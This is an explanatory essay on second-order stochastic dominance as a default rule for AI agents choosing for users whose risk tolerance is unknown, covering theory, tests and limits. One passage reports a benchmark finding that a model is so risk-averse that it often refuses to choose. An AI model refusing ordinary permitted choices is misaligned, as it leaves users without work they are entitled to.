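# Second-order stochastic dominance as a default choice rule for agents that do not know their user's risk tolerance

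## The problem of choosing for a user whose risk tolerance is unknown

Second-order stochastic dominance is a relation between options with uncertain outcomes that economists worked out around 1970. If one option dominates another in this sense, everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk will find it at least as good, however strongly they dislike risk. The relation is therefore a candidate rule for AI agents that book travel, buy insurance or move money for users whose risk tolerance they do not know.

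Suppose an agent has to buy a plane ticket for a traveller who has a meeting to attend and has set aside $1,000. A non-refundable fare costs $300, but there is a 1/4 chance that the meeting moves to another day, in which case the traveller loses the ticket and pays $400 for a new one. A refundable fare costs $420, and the airline exchanges it for free. The non-refundable fare leaves $700 with probability 3/4 and $300 with probability 1/4, an average of $600, while the refundable fare leaves $580 either way. A consultant who flies every week can reasonably take the non-refundable fare, because the losses average out over many trips. Someone whose $1,000 also has to cover the hotel can reasonably give up $20 on average to be sure of the $580. The agent cannot tell from "Book me a flight" which of them it is working for. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) begins with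 a similar case, in which a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a very long layover on a non-refundable ticket.

### Payoffs, utility and risk aversion

An action's payoff distribution consists of its possible payoffs and their probabilities. The cumulative distribution function F represents this distribution by giving, for each amount x, the probability F(x) that the payoff is x or less. For the cheap fare, F is 0 below $300, 1/4 from $300 to just under $700, and 1 from $700 on. For the refundable fare, F jumps from 0 to 1 at $580.

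Expected-utility theory describes a person by a utility function u, which assigns a number to every payoff. The person takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of u(x) weighted by the probability of each payoff x. If u(x) = x, the person is risk-neutral and only the average payoff matters. A risk-neutral person buys the cheap fare because its average payoff is $600, compared with $580 for the other fare.

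A utility function is concave when each further unit of payoff adds no more than the one before. The natural logarithm is an example: going from $300 to $400 adds 0.29 to it, and going from $600 to $700 adds only 0.15. In expected-utility theory this is what risk aversion amounts to. A person with concave utility never prefers a gamble to a sure payment of the gamble's average, because the gains above the average count for less than the losses below it. (Risk neutrality is the limiting case, where every unit adds the same.)

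A traveller with logarithmic utility values the cheap fare's gamble as highly as a sure $566, which is the gamble's certainty equivalent for that traveller. Because this is below $580, the traveller prefers the refundable ticket. If a traveller's utility is instead the square root of the payoff, the function is still concave but less strongly curved. The certainty equivalent is then $584, so this traveller prefers the cheap fare. Both travellers are risk-averse, so even an agent that knew for certain that its user disliked risk could not choose between these tickets on that basis alone.

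*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities study, makes the same point with two diners. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one that takes reservations, and both put the chance of getting a table at the new restaurant at about 50%. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. The study treats attitude to risk as a third factor in choice, alongside a person's values and beliefs. Expected-utility theory instead represents that attitude through the shape of the utility function u, and so does second-order dominance.

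### Two orders of dominance, and the rule

Let action A have the cumulative distribution function F and action B the function G. A first-order dominates B when A is no more likely than B to end at or below any given level, and less likely for at least one level:

F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x, with F(x) < G(x) for some x.

If another website sells the same non-refundable ticket for $280 instead of $300, the user is left with $720 or $320 rather than $700 or $300. The cheaper offer first-order dominates the $300 one, so everyone who prefers more money to less will take it, including people who like risk.

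Second-order dominance compares running totals of the two functions. A second-order dominates B when the area under F, counted from the worst payoffs up to any level x, is never larger than the area under G, and is smaller for at least one level:

∫ F(t) dt ≤ ∫ G(t) dt for every x, both integrals running from −∞ to x, with < for some x.

A can do worse than B at some levels and still second-order dominate it, provided that A has done sufficiently better at lower levels. Suppose the airline cuts the refundable fare to $390, leaving the traveller with a sure $610. The refundable fare then accumulates no area up to $610, while the cheap fare accumulates area from $300. At $700 the totals are 90 for the refundable fare and 100 for the cheap one, and beyond that both grow at the same rate. The refundable fare's total is never higher, so it second-order dominates, and no risk-averse traveller would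 choose the cheap fare over it. It does not first-order dominate, because the cheap fare offers a 3/4 chance of $700, which a traveller who enjoys risk might prefer. At the original price of $420, neither fare second-order dominates the other, because the cheap fare has the larger total at $580 (70 against 0) and the refundable fare has the larger total at $700 (120 against 100).

*Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969) and *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (Hanoch and Levy, 1969) brought these orderings into economics and tied them to expected utility. The area condition holds exactly when every increasing concave utility function ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) showed that when two prospects have the same average, the worse one amounts to the better one plus noise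 that averages zero. This result is one of several equivalent tests for the relation.

Under the default rule, if an available action second-order stochastically dominates every alternative, apart from any with the same payoff distribution, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows a fallback, which might be to ask the user, to stay with the reference option (whatever happens if the agent does nothing or carries on as usual), or to choose cautiously, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's Risk Principle recommends.

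The action in the first clause is a *dominating* action, which is a much stronger condition than being *undominated*. An action is undominated if no alternative on the menu second-order dominates it. With the refundable fare at $420, both tickets are undominated and neither is dominating. If an agency also sells the same refundable ticket for $450, the agent can rule out that offer, but it still has no basis for choosing between the other two. Every finite menu has at least one undominated action, and many menus have a lot of them. Being undominated guarantees only that, for each alternative with a different distribution, some risk-averse person would prefer the action to that alternative, and the user may not be that person. An agent therefore can't assume that an undominated action is safe for all cautious users.

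### Why the agent cannot just look up the user's attitude

People's attitudes to risk vary too much for a developer to measure the typical attitude once and build it in. The standard demonstration is an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), which Clatterbuck and colleagues review. Subjects chose ten times between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10, while the chance of the higher prize rose in steps from 1/10 to certainty. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. Depending on the condition, 56–81% of participants kept choosing the safer lottery for longer, 13–29% switched at the risk-neutral point and 6–15% switched earlier. So most people are risk-averse, which suits a rule built on risk aversion, but they differ in degree, and the rule does not apply to a minority of people.

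If an agent tests its user's risk tolerance, the result depends heavily on the test. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) gave 198 students four common tasks. The students chose between paired lotteries in a list like Holt and Laury's; collected boxes for money, knowing that one box in a hundred hid a "bomb" that would wipe out their earnings; chose between a lottery and each of a series of sure amounts; and picked one lottery from a menu of six. Rank correlations between the tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. On average, a single degree of risk aversion could explain a student's choices in both tasks for 2.8 of the 6 possible pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated subjects choosing at random. Also, 28% of the students made a risk-loving choice in at least one task, so the same person can be classed as risk-averse on one test but not on the next.

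The students seem to have knowingly chosen different amounts of risk in different settings, rather than being confused. Those with better number skills were no more consistent, and on average students rated their own choices as riskier in the tasks where they took more risk. A better questionnaire would not remove this kind of inconsistency.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which pooled 358 measures of risk preference from panels with 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Answers to different questions about willingness to take risks were moderately correlated (0.41), but the correlation between different types of measure, such as a self-description and a lottery task, was about 0.1 or less. Lottery-style tasks, which are the measures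 that yield a utility function, also had a reliability of only 0.25, compared with 0.61 for self-described willingness.

People's attitudes to risk are consistent enough across areas of life to be worth measuring. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a large German survey in which a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in self-reported risk attitudes across areas such as health, driving and money. They suggest starting by asking users how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10, and sorting them into a few broad classes. This is sensible, and probably the best a quick method can do. But broad classes are too coarse for choosing between closely matched options. For example, the logarithmic traveller and the square-root traveller could both answer "4" but want different tickets.

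Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent could learn its user's preferences from instructions or past choices. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write a prompt describing their preferences for an AI agent. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw the choices, another saw the prompt, and each predicted what the person would do in 13 similar problems. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the prompt 71%, while random guessing would get 50%. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written prompt. Choices are therefore informative and easy to collect, but the copy that saw all 13 was still wrong roughly a quarter of the time, on problems closely modelled on those it had seen. When participants had to delegate their decisions to one of the two agents, they did not choose the more accurate one significantly more often than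 chance.

If a developer doesn't choose a default, the agent acts on whatever attitude to risk the model picked up in training. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and measured the sure amount that each treated as equally good. For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which the researchers classify as risk-neutral. Most leading models of 2026 are also close to risk-neutral and treat many different situations as expected-value calculations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 is so risk-averse that it often refuses to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that these stylised even-odds gambles may not predict what a model does during a real task. If the attitudes do carry over, most agents would buy the $300 ticket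 for both the consultant and the traveller with the hotel bill, without either having a say in the choice.

### The agent as proxy and the agent as tool

The right default depends on the agent's relationship to its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two models. On the proxy model, the agent represents its user, much like an estate executor, and should take the risks the user would take. On the off-the-shelf model, the agent is a tool for getting good results. The developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits, and users exercise control by choosing among products with known track records, as savers choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive retirement portfolios.

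The tool and proxy models reflect different views of why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet, and the bet pays off. If caution is only a means to having money, a view that fits the tool model, the client has lost nothing. But if the client also minds having such risks taken with the savings, which fits the proxy model, something has gone wrong even though the balance is higher.

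An agent acting for a user needs a default when it does not yet know the user's risk tolerance. The default should commit the user to as little as possible that they might reject, and the agent should revise it as evidence comes in. A dominating action meets that standard unusually well, since any risk-averse user who shared the agent's view of the odds would be content with it. When no available action dominates the others, the agent has a strong reason to find out more before acting.

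A tool's default is closer to a product specification. It applies to every customer, perhaps permanently, so the developer must be able to defend it to all of them and describe it in advance clearly enough that they can predict what the product will do. Dominance makes the default easier to defend because the developer doesn't have to claim to know the right degree of caution. It helps less with describing the default, because when no available action dominates the others, the choice depends on the fallback rule. A developer who publishes the dominance rule but leaves the fallback vague therefore tells customers little about what the product will do.

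Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool, partly because good data on individual users are hard to get. They also list compromises, including an agent that starts out risk-neutral and becomes slightly more cautious as it deals with a cautious user. This agent buys the $300 ticket for everyone until it learns otherwise. An agent that started from dominance would buy the refundable ticket for everyone if it cost $390, but would use its fallback if it cost $420.

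## How to test whether one action dominates the others

An agent that knows the payoffs and probabilities of every available action can test for second-order dominance exactly, with one sort and a few running sums per comparison. If it has only estimated them, for example by simulating each action a thousand times, the test is much harder, because dominance can depend on outcomes too rare to appear in the sample.

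### Four equivalent conditions

Let X be the payoff of action A and Y the payoff of action B, with cumulative distribution functions F and G and finite averages. Each of the following conditions holds exactly when every user with an increasing concave utility function finds A at least as good as B:

1. The area under F up to t is no larger than the area under G up to t, for every t.
2. E[min(X, t)] ≥ E[min(Y, t)] for every t.
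3. The average of the worst p share of A's outcomes is at least as high as the average of the worst p share of B's, for every p between 0 and 1.
4. Y has the same distribution as X plus noise whose mean, given X, is at most zero.

If the two distributions also differ, A second-order dominates B.

The quantity in condition 2 is A's average payoff when anything above t counts only as t. It measures what A is worth to a user who has a bill of t to pay and no use for money beyond that. This capped average carries the same information as the area. A payoff x below t adds to the area under F along the whole stretch from x to t, in proportion to its probability, so the area up to t equals the average shortfall, E[max(t − X, 0)]. Since min(X, t) is t minus the shortfall,

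E[min(X, t)] = t − (area under F up to t).

With the refundable fare at $390, the areas at $700 were 90 for the refundable ticket and 100 for the cheap one, so their averages capped at $700 are $610 and $600. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) and *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) both use the shortfall form of dominance, which a computer can estimate by averaging over samples.

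Condition 3 fixes a share of outcomes instead of a payoff level. To get from tail averages to capped averages, we keep the worst share p of A's outcomes and replace the rest with t. The average is then p × (A's tail average at p) + (1 − p) × t. It is lowest when p is the share of outcomes below t, where it equals A's capped average, E[min(X, t)]. So if A's tail averages are at least as high as B's for every p, A's capped averages are at least as high for every t. The converse follows in the same way, because p times the tail average is the largest value of E[min(X, t)] − (1 − p)t as t varies. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use the tail form for their statistical tests because p always runs from 0 to 1, whatever the units of the payoff.

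The noise condition explains why risk-averse users agree. Suppose Y has the distribution of X + ε, where E[ε | X] ≤ 0. For any increasing concave u,

E[u(X + ε) | X] ≤ u(X + E[ε | X]) ≤ u(X).

The first step is Jensen's inequality: a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. The second step holds because u is increasing and the noise does not raise the average. Averaging over X gives E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)]. MIT lecture notes give this proof for two prospects with equal means, and notes from National Taiwan University state the version with unequal means used here. Proving the converse, that dominance implies such noise exists, is harder and relies on a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. Roughly, one tries to move probability from X's payoffs to Y's so that the average destination from each starting payoff is no higher than the start. If this is impossible, some increasing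 concave u gives Y a higher expected utility than X.

### Why capped utilities are enough

The agent has to check only the capped utility functions, min(x, t), because every other concave utility function is a weighted sum of them.

Suppose the payoffs of the two actions, pooled and sorted, are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and let sᵢ be the slope of u between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁. Concavity means that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ₋₁, and because u is increasing, no slope is negative. At every payoff on the list,

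u(x) = constant + (s₁ − s₂) min(x, x₂) + (s₂ − s₃) min(x, x₃) + … + sₙ₋₁ min(x, xₙ).

We can check this between xⱼ and xⱼ₊₁, where the terms capped at xⱼ or lower are flat and the remaining terms rise one for one with x. The weights of those rising terms add up to sⱼ. E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] is therefore the same weighted sum of the gaps E[min(X, xᵢ)] − E[min(Y, xᵢ)]. None of the weights is negative, so if no gap is negative, the sum can't be either.

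The check is also no stricter than it needs to be. Each capped function is concave and never decreases, so if A fails at some t, a user with that utility function would prefer B. The function is flat above t, but adding a tiny upward slope makes it strictly increasing without changing the ranking. For continuous payoffs, the sum becomes an integral over t. Cen and colleagues use this correspondence between weightings of thresholds and utility functions to turn dominance into something an algorithm can optimise.

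### Two quick screens and the algorithm

Two values of t are easy to check. If t is above every payoff, the cap has no effect and E[min(X, t)] is just the mean. **A dominating action A therefore has the highest mean on the menu.** If t is the lowest payoff of some alternative, that alternative's capped average is exactly t, and A can match it only if A never pays less than t. **So A also has the highest minimum.** If A and an alternative share the same lowest payoff, A must be no more likely to pay that amount.

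Comparing means and minimums is enough to rule out dominance in an example from the National Taiwan University notes. One asset returns 1%, 7% or 12% with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the other returns 3%, 5% or 8% with equal probability. The first has the higher mean (6.75% against 5.33%), but the second has the higher minimum (3% against 1%), so neither dominates.

The mean minus the standard deviation should not be used as a third screen, because it can rank an action below one that it dominates. For example, an action that yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 27, so it scores −8. A sure 10 scores 10, although the first action never yields less. Nitsure and colleagues list measures that are consistent with second-order dominance, including the mean minus the average shortfall below the mean.

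For actions with finitely many payoffs, the whole procedure is short:

1. Take the action with the highest mean as the candidate. If several tie, take the one with the lowest variance.
2. If any alternative has a higher minimum than the candidate, stop. The menu has no dominating action.
3. For each alternative, pool its payoffs with the candidate's and compute both capped averages at every pooled payoff.
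4. If the candidate's capped average is never lower, against any alternative, take the candidate. Otherwise use the fallback.

The tie-break in the first step works because, when the means are equal, the dominated action is the dominating one plus noise that averages zero, which raises the variance. In the third step, checking only the pooled payoffs is enough because each capped average is a straight line between neighbouring payoffs, so a gap that is not negative at either end can't be negative in between. Caps outside the range of payoffs need no check, because both capped averages equal t below the lowest payoff and stay at the means above the highest. Since the first step leaves a single candidate, a menu of k actions needs at most k − 1 full comparisons.

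With continuous payoffs, the agent usually also needs to check only a short list of points. The gap between the two areas can switch between growing and shrinking only where F and G cross, so the agent checks the gap at the crossings and the two ends. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a wider family of dominance relations. One normal distribution second-order dominates another exactly when its mean is at least as high and its standard deviation is no larger, with at least one of them strictly better.

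Some menus are too large to list, such as all the ways of splitting savings between funds. The standard method expresses dominance as a set of linear constraints, and the number of extra variables grows with the square of the number of possible payoffs. Dai and colleagues avoid this by sampling payoffs and checking for violations only at those values. Their solver looks for the best action among those that dominate one fixed reference, which is a weaker condition than dominating every other action on the menu.

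### A worked menu

Suppose A pays 60 or 100 at even odds, B pays 40 or 110 at even odds, and C pays 50, 70 or 90 with equal chance. The means are 80, 75 and 70 and the minimums are 60, 40 and 50, so A passes both screens. The capped averages at the pooled payoffs are:

| t | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 |
| 70 | 65 | 55 | 63.3 |
| 90 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
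| 100 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 110 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

A's column is never below either of the other two, so A second-order dominates both B and C. It does not first-order dominate either of them, because B has a 1/2 probability of yielding more than 100, which A never does, and C yields more than 60 with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for A.

The gaps in the table, weighted according to a user's utility function, also give A's margin over B in expected utility for that user. For logarithmic utility and the payoffs 40, 60, 100 and 110, the weights on the caps at 60, 100 and 110 are about 0.0075, 0.0032 and 0.0095. The gaps in A's favor at those caps are 10, 10 and 5. The weighted sum is 0.155, which equals the difference between the two expected logarithms.

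B is also A plus noise. After a payoff of 60, let the noise be −20 with probability 4/5 and +50 with probability 1/5. After 100, let it be −60 with probability 1/5 and +10 with probability 4/5. The result is 40 or 110 at even odds, and the noise averages −6 after 60 and −4 after 100. The more obvious construction takes 20 off A's low payoff and adds 10 to its high payoff. This breaks condition 4, because the noise after 100 has a positive mean, but it is still enough to show that B is worse for risk-averse people. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) shows that a change makes a position worse for them if its expected value is negative in adverse scenarios. Here the change averages −20 over the bad outcome and −5 over both outcomes. A concave utility function is at least as steep at 60 as at 100, so the loss of 20 outweighs the gain of 10.

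An action can pass both screens and still not dominate the others. For example, the menu might also include an action D that pays 50 with probability 1/10 and 75 with probability 9/10. A passes both screens against D, because D's mean of 72.5 and minimum of 50 are both lower than A's. But at t = 75, D's capped average is 72.5 and A's is only 67.5. A user who needs 75 would therefore prefer D, and the enlarged menu has no dominating action.

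If we drop D and change A to pay 39 or 1,000, A's mean rises to 519.5, but its minimum falls below B's. At t = 40, A's capped average is 39.5 and B's is 40, so A no longer dominates B. B doesn't dominate A either, because A's mean is far higher. Most people would readily choose A, and logarithmic utility ranks it well above B. Users who would choose B include the one who needs exactly 40 and anyone with the smooth utility function −1/x³, for whom the drop from 40 to 39 lowers utility more than the rise from 110 to 1,000 increases it. A one-unit shortfall in the worst outcome is enough to remove the guarantee, which is the main reason for relaxed forms of dominance that exclude such users.

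### When the probabilities are estimates

This sensitivity to the worst outcomes is a problem when the distributions are estimated from data. Suppose the agent learned the payoffs of the original A from 1,000 simulated runs. A paid 60 or 100 every time, but it could in principle fail and pay 0. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of 1,000 runs without a failure would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, generalizes this calculation as the rule of three: after no events in n patients, the upper limit on the event's probability is 3/n. The guide warns that zero observed events do not show that a drug has no adverse effects.

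A failure rate of 0.3% lowers A's mean only from 80 to 79.76. But A's capped average at t = 40 becomes 0.997 × 40 = 39.88, against 40 for B, so A no longer dominates B. The same is true for any failure rate above zero. Even three million runs without a failure would only bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, so they would not prove that A dominates.

If B can also fail and pay 0, A can dominate B only if its failure rate is no higher than B's, so the agent has to compare two rates that are both close to zero. Running more simulations is a poor way to do that. The agent does much better if it knows the lowest payoff from another source, such as a refund clause that limits the user's loss.

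### What a statistical test can establish

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis when the data would be improbable if that hypothesis were true. Not rejecting the null is weak evidence for it, because the sample may be too small to show that it is false. The conclusions a dominance test can support therefore depend on which hypothesis its designer chose as the null.

The null hypothesis in most tests is that A dominates B. Davidson and Duclos (2006), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, point out that such a test cannot establish dominance, because rejecting the null shows that A does not dominate B, but failing to reject it does not show that A does. An agent that treated non-rejection as proof would find dominance most often where it had the least data. *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance via Copula Derivatives* (2026), which compares outcomes at given values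 of another variable, still uses the null that dominance holds at every point, and a large enough violation anywhere counts against it. *Clustering based on Stochastic Dominance* (2026) instead tests the null that the two distributions are equal. Rejecting equality does not by itself establish dominance, since distributions can differ without either dominating, as those of A and D do.

Davidson and Duclos instead take non-dominance as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it leaves only dominance. One version of their test computes the gap between the two cumulative distribution functions at each payoff level, divides it by its standard error, and takes the smallest ratio. It rejects non-dominance only if that ratio is large enough.

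When payoffs are continuous, a test can never reject non-dominance over the whole range. Both actions' dominance functions are zero at the very bottom, so there is no gap to detect. At the lowest observation in the pooled sample, the gap is about 1 standard error however large the sample is, and a 5% test needs 1.645. Davidson and Duclos therefore test for dominance only above some floor, and look for the lowest floor at which the test still rejects non-dominance. For second-order dominance, a floor limits the guarantee to users whose utility is a straight line below it, which excludes the users who care most about how bad the worst outcomes are.

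Small samples can also make a test so cautious that it misses many real cases of dominance. In simulations where the null was only just true, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected 0.4% of the time with 32 observations of one distribution and 19 of the other, and 4.4% of the time with samples in the thousands. Davidson and Duclos got much more reliable results from a bootstrap, which draws new samples from distributions fitted to the data. Their method covers first-order dominance. Davidson extends it to higher orders in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, but each bootstrap then requires a numerical optimisation.

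### The tests for comparing language models

Nitsure and colleagues developed a second-order test for choosing between language models that treats a model's scores on a set of prompts as payoffs. For each fraction p, the test averages the worst p share of a model's scores and multiplies that average by p, which gives a curve for each model. Model A dominates model B if A's curve is never below B's. The researchers square the gap between the curves, add up the squares over the values of p where B's curve is higher, and divide by the sum of the squares over all p. This violation ratio is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does.

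The null hypothesis is that the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, so rejecting it is evidence for A. The test rejects it when the estimated ratio is far enough below the threshold given the sampling error, which the researchers estimate from 1,000 bootstrap samples. To compare many models, they test every pair, divide the permitted error rate by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction), and combine the results into a ranking.

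On 5,000 instruction-following prompts, Flan-T5 came sixth of 12 models by mean win rate, which leaderboards often use, but close to last on the dominance rankings. Win rate measures how often a model does better than its rivals but not how badly it does when it loses, whereas the second-order test gives weight to the worst results.

But a rejection supports only *almost* dominance. Nitsure and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. The action that pays 39 or 1,000 has a violation ratio of about one in a million against B, so with enough data it would pass at any of these thresholds, even though some risk-averse users prefer B. The researchers also offer a relative test without a threshold, which ranks each model by its average violation ratio against all the others. With two models, this amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The ranking is useful for picking a model, but an agent can't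 use it to claim that every risk-averse user would agree. The theory behind the tests also assumes bounded scores with a smooth density, which fits averaged quality scores better than an airline ticket that leaves the user with $700 or $300.

An agent looking for a dominating action can skip the Bonferroni correction, because it acts only if its candidate passes the test against every alternative. If the candidate does not dominate some alternative, a wrong claim requires the test against that alternative to reject a true null, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds only if the agent picks the candidate using separate runs, since the candidate may otherwise lead because of luck in the test data.

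*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to outcomes with several measures, such as a user's money and time, that the tester does not want to combine into one score. Its test is for almost first-order dominance, so it does not rely on risk aversion.

### Testing while the data come in

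An agent that runs its own simulations can check the result after each batch and stop when the result is favorable. This invalidates an ordinary test, because every extra check is another chance of a false rejection. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that remain valid however often the agent checks.

A betting game can test whether A first-order dominates B. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets at some payoff level z. The sceptic wins the stake if A's payoff is at or below z and B's is above it, loses the stake in the opposite case, and otherwise gets it back. If A dominates, its payoff is at or below z no more often than B's, so the sceptic can't expect to make money at any level. The chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is therefore at most 5%, and the agent can reject dominance as soon as it reaches $20. In one simulation the test needed 116.7 observations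 on average, compared with 126.0 for the fastest of three conventional tests. When Arnold and colleagues monitored the conventional tests continuously, their false rejection rates rose well above 5%. The second-order test is similar and requires a finite lower limit on payoffs.

An agent can use these tests to drop a candidate early but not to confirm dominance, because dominance is their null hypothesis. For the reverse problem of confirming first-order dominance, Arnold and colleagues proved that no single bet of this kind can gain evidence in every case of true dominance. The obstacle is the region where the two distributions almost touch, as it was for Davidson and Duclos twenty years earlier. To confirm dominance, the agent must therefore fix a limited range of payoff levels in advance and assume a minimum gap between the distributions across that range.

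Testing for dominance is quite manageable when the agent knows the possible payoffs and only the odds are uncertain. Suppose the contracts specify that A pays 60 or 100 and B pays 40 or 110. At t = 40, both capped averages are 40 whatever the odds, so the agent doesn't need to test that point. The hardest remaining comparison is between the means, which differ by 5, with standard deviations of 20 and 35. With n independent runs of each action, the standard error of the difference is about 40/√n. Using a 5% test, the agent needs about 180 runs of each action for an even chance of confirming that A dominates, and about 700 for a 95% chance.

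## What the guarantee assumes about the user and the probabilities

A dominating action is acceptable to every user who is risk-averse in the quantity the agent measured, maximises expected utility and assigns the same probabilities as the agent. Users can fail any of these conditions, and some failures are common enough to plan for.

### Risk aversion in the quantity measured

Suppose a user has to pay a $100 fine tonight, and the office accepts only the full amount. The agent can get the user either a sure $50 or an even chance of $100 or nothing. Both options average $50, and the gamble is the sure payment plus noise, so the sure $50 second-order dominates the gamble. But the user can't pay the fine with $50, and the gamble gives a 1/2 chance of paying it, so this user reasonably prefers the gamble.

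If the user has a $100 bill and paying part of it is no help, their utility function is flat below $100 and jumps at $100, so it isn't concave. The capped utility functions of the previous section, min(x, t), also describe someone with a bill to pay, but they are concave because each dollar helps equally until the bill is paid and further dollars add nothing. The agent therefore needs to know whether paying half the bill would do the user half as much good as paying all of it.

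If the user cares only about being able to pay the fine, the agent can replace dollar payoffs with 1 if the user can pay it and 0 otherwise. One option then dominates another if it has a higher chance of covering the fine. By this measure the gamble first-order dominates the sure $50, which reverses the ranking even though the options are the same.

Deadlines work the same way. A train always gets the user to an interview ten minutes late, while a bus arrives ten minutes early or thirty minutes late at even odds. Measured in minutes, the train dominates. But if the interviewer turns latecomers away, only the bus is worth taking. Sales targets and exam pass marks can have the same effect. So can insurance, because a user whose insurer covers all losses can only gain from a gamble.

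The problem can arise without a threshold. Suppose a user has $120 to spend on fuel. One supplier charges $2.50 a litre, and another will charge $2 or $3 at even odds. An agent that compares prices finds that the fixed price dominates. But the fixed price buys 48 litres, while the uncertain one buys 60 or 40, an average of 50. A user who is risk-neutral in litres prefers the uncertain price, and so does one with logarithmic utility in litres. Second-order dominance carries over if the quantity the user cares about is an increasing concave function of the measured one. Litres are a convex function of the price saved, so dominance doesn't carry over here. First-order dominance carries over under any increasing function, so it is much less sensitive to the choice of units.

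Many choices also involve more than one quantity, such as money and time. The $390 refundable fare leaves the traveller only $10 better off on average than the cheap fare. If the refundable flight takes four hours longer, it no longer dominates for anyone who values an hour at more than $2.50.

Testing each quantity separately is also not enough to establish dominance. Suppose one booking gives the user an even chance of getting both a concert ticket and a hotel room or getting neither, and another gives an even chance of only the ticket or only the room. Each booking offers a 1/2 chance of the ticket and the same chance of the room, so they tie on both tests. A user who can't attend the concert without a room would prefer the first booking, while a user who just wants something to do that weekend would prefer the second. Concave utility functions of the two quantities can represent both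 users' preferences, so neither booking dominates the other.

### Users who do not maximise expected utility

Rank-dependent utility, a common alternative to expected utility, lets an outcome's weight depend on how good the outcome is relative to the others as well as on its probability. A weighting function w, which rises from 0 to 1, transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, and

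weight of an outcome = w(probability of that outcome or better) − w(probability of something better).

The person multiplies each utility by its weight and adds the results. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If w(p) = p², three equally likely outcomes receive weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 from worst to best. Such a person is pessimistic, in the sense that they give bad outcomes more weight than their probability.

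Chew, Karni and Safra (1987), in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*, identified the rank-dependent preferences that always respect second-order dominance. They are those with a concave utility function and a convex w, of which p² is an example. The tail averages of the previous section explain why these conditions are enough. With linear utility and the weights above, the person's valuation equals

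2/9 × (worst outcome) + 4/9 × (average of the worst two) + 1/3 × (average of all three).

A dominating action has tail averages at least as high at every level, so it does at least as well in this sum. Any convex w gives a sum of this kind with no negative weights. The result also holds with concave utility, because applying it to both actions' payoffs preserves the dominance. The guarantee therefore covers many people who depart from expected utility, provided they do so in a pessimistic direction.

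However, people often overweight small chances of large prizes, which is optimistic. In *The Data of Levy and Levy (2002)*, Peter Wakker (2003) gives the formulas that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. These formulas give a 1% chance of the best outcome a weight of about 5.5%. A person who follows them prefers a 1% chance of $100 to a sure $1, although the sure dollar dominates the gamble.

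Those formulas belong to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses count about twice as much as gains of the same size, and the value function is concave for gains but convex for losses, so a second $50 loss hurts less than the first. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a sure loss of $50 has a value of −70 and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing has a value of −59, so a person with these preferences takes the gamble even though the sure loss dominates it.

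Brooks, Peters and Zank (2011), in *Risk Behaviour for Gain, Loss and Mixed Prospects*, review the conditions under which prospect theory respects dominance. The value function must be concave for losses as well as gains, and the weighting of probabilities must be pessimistic throughout. Most estimates contradict both conditions, but a prospect-theory user will still accept some dominating actions. For example, if the traveller sees both fares as losses, the $390 refundable ticket has a value of −429 and the cheap one −451, because the traveller overweights the 1/4 chance of paying $700. Such a user is less willing to accept a sure loss when the alternative offers a good chance of losing nothing.

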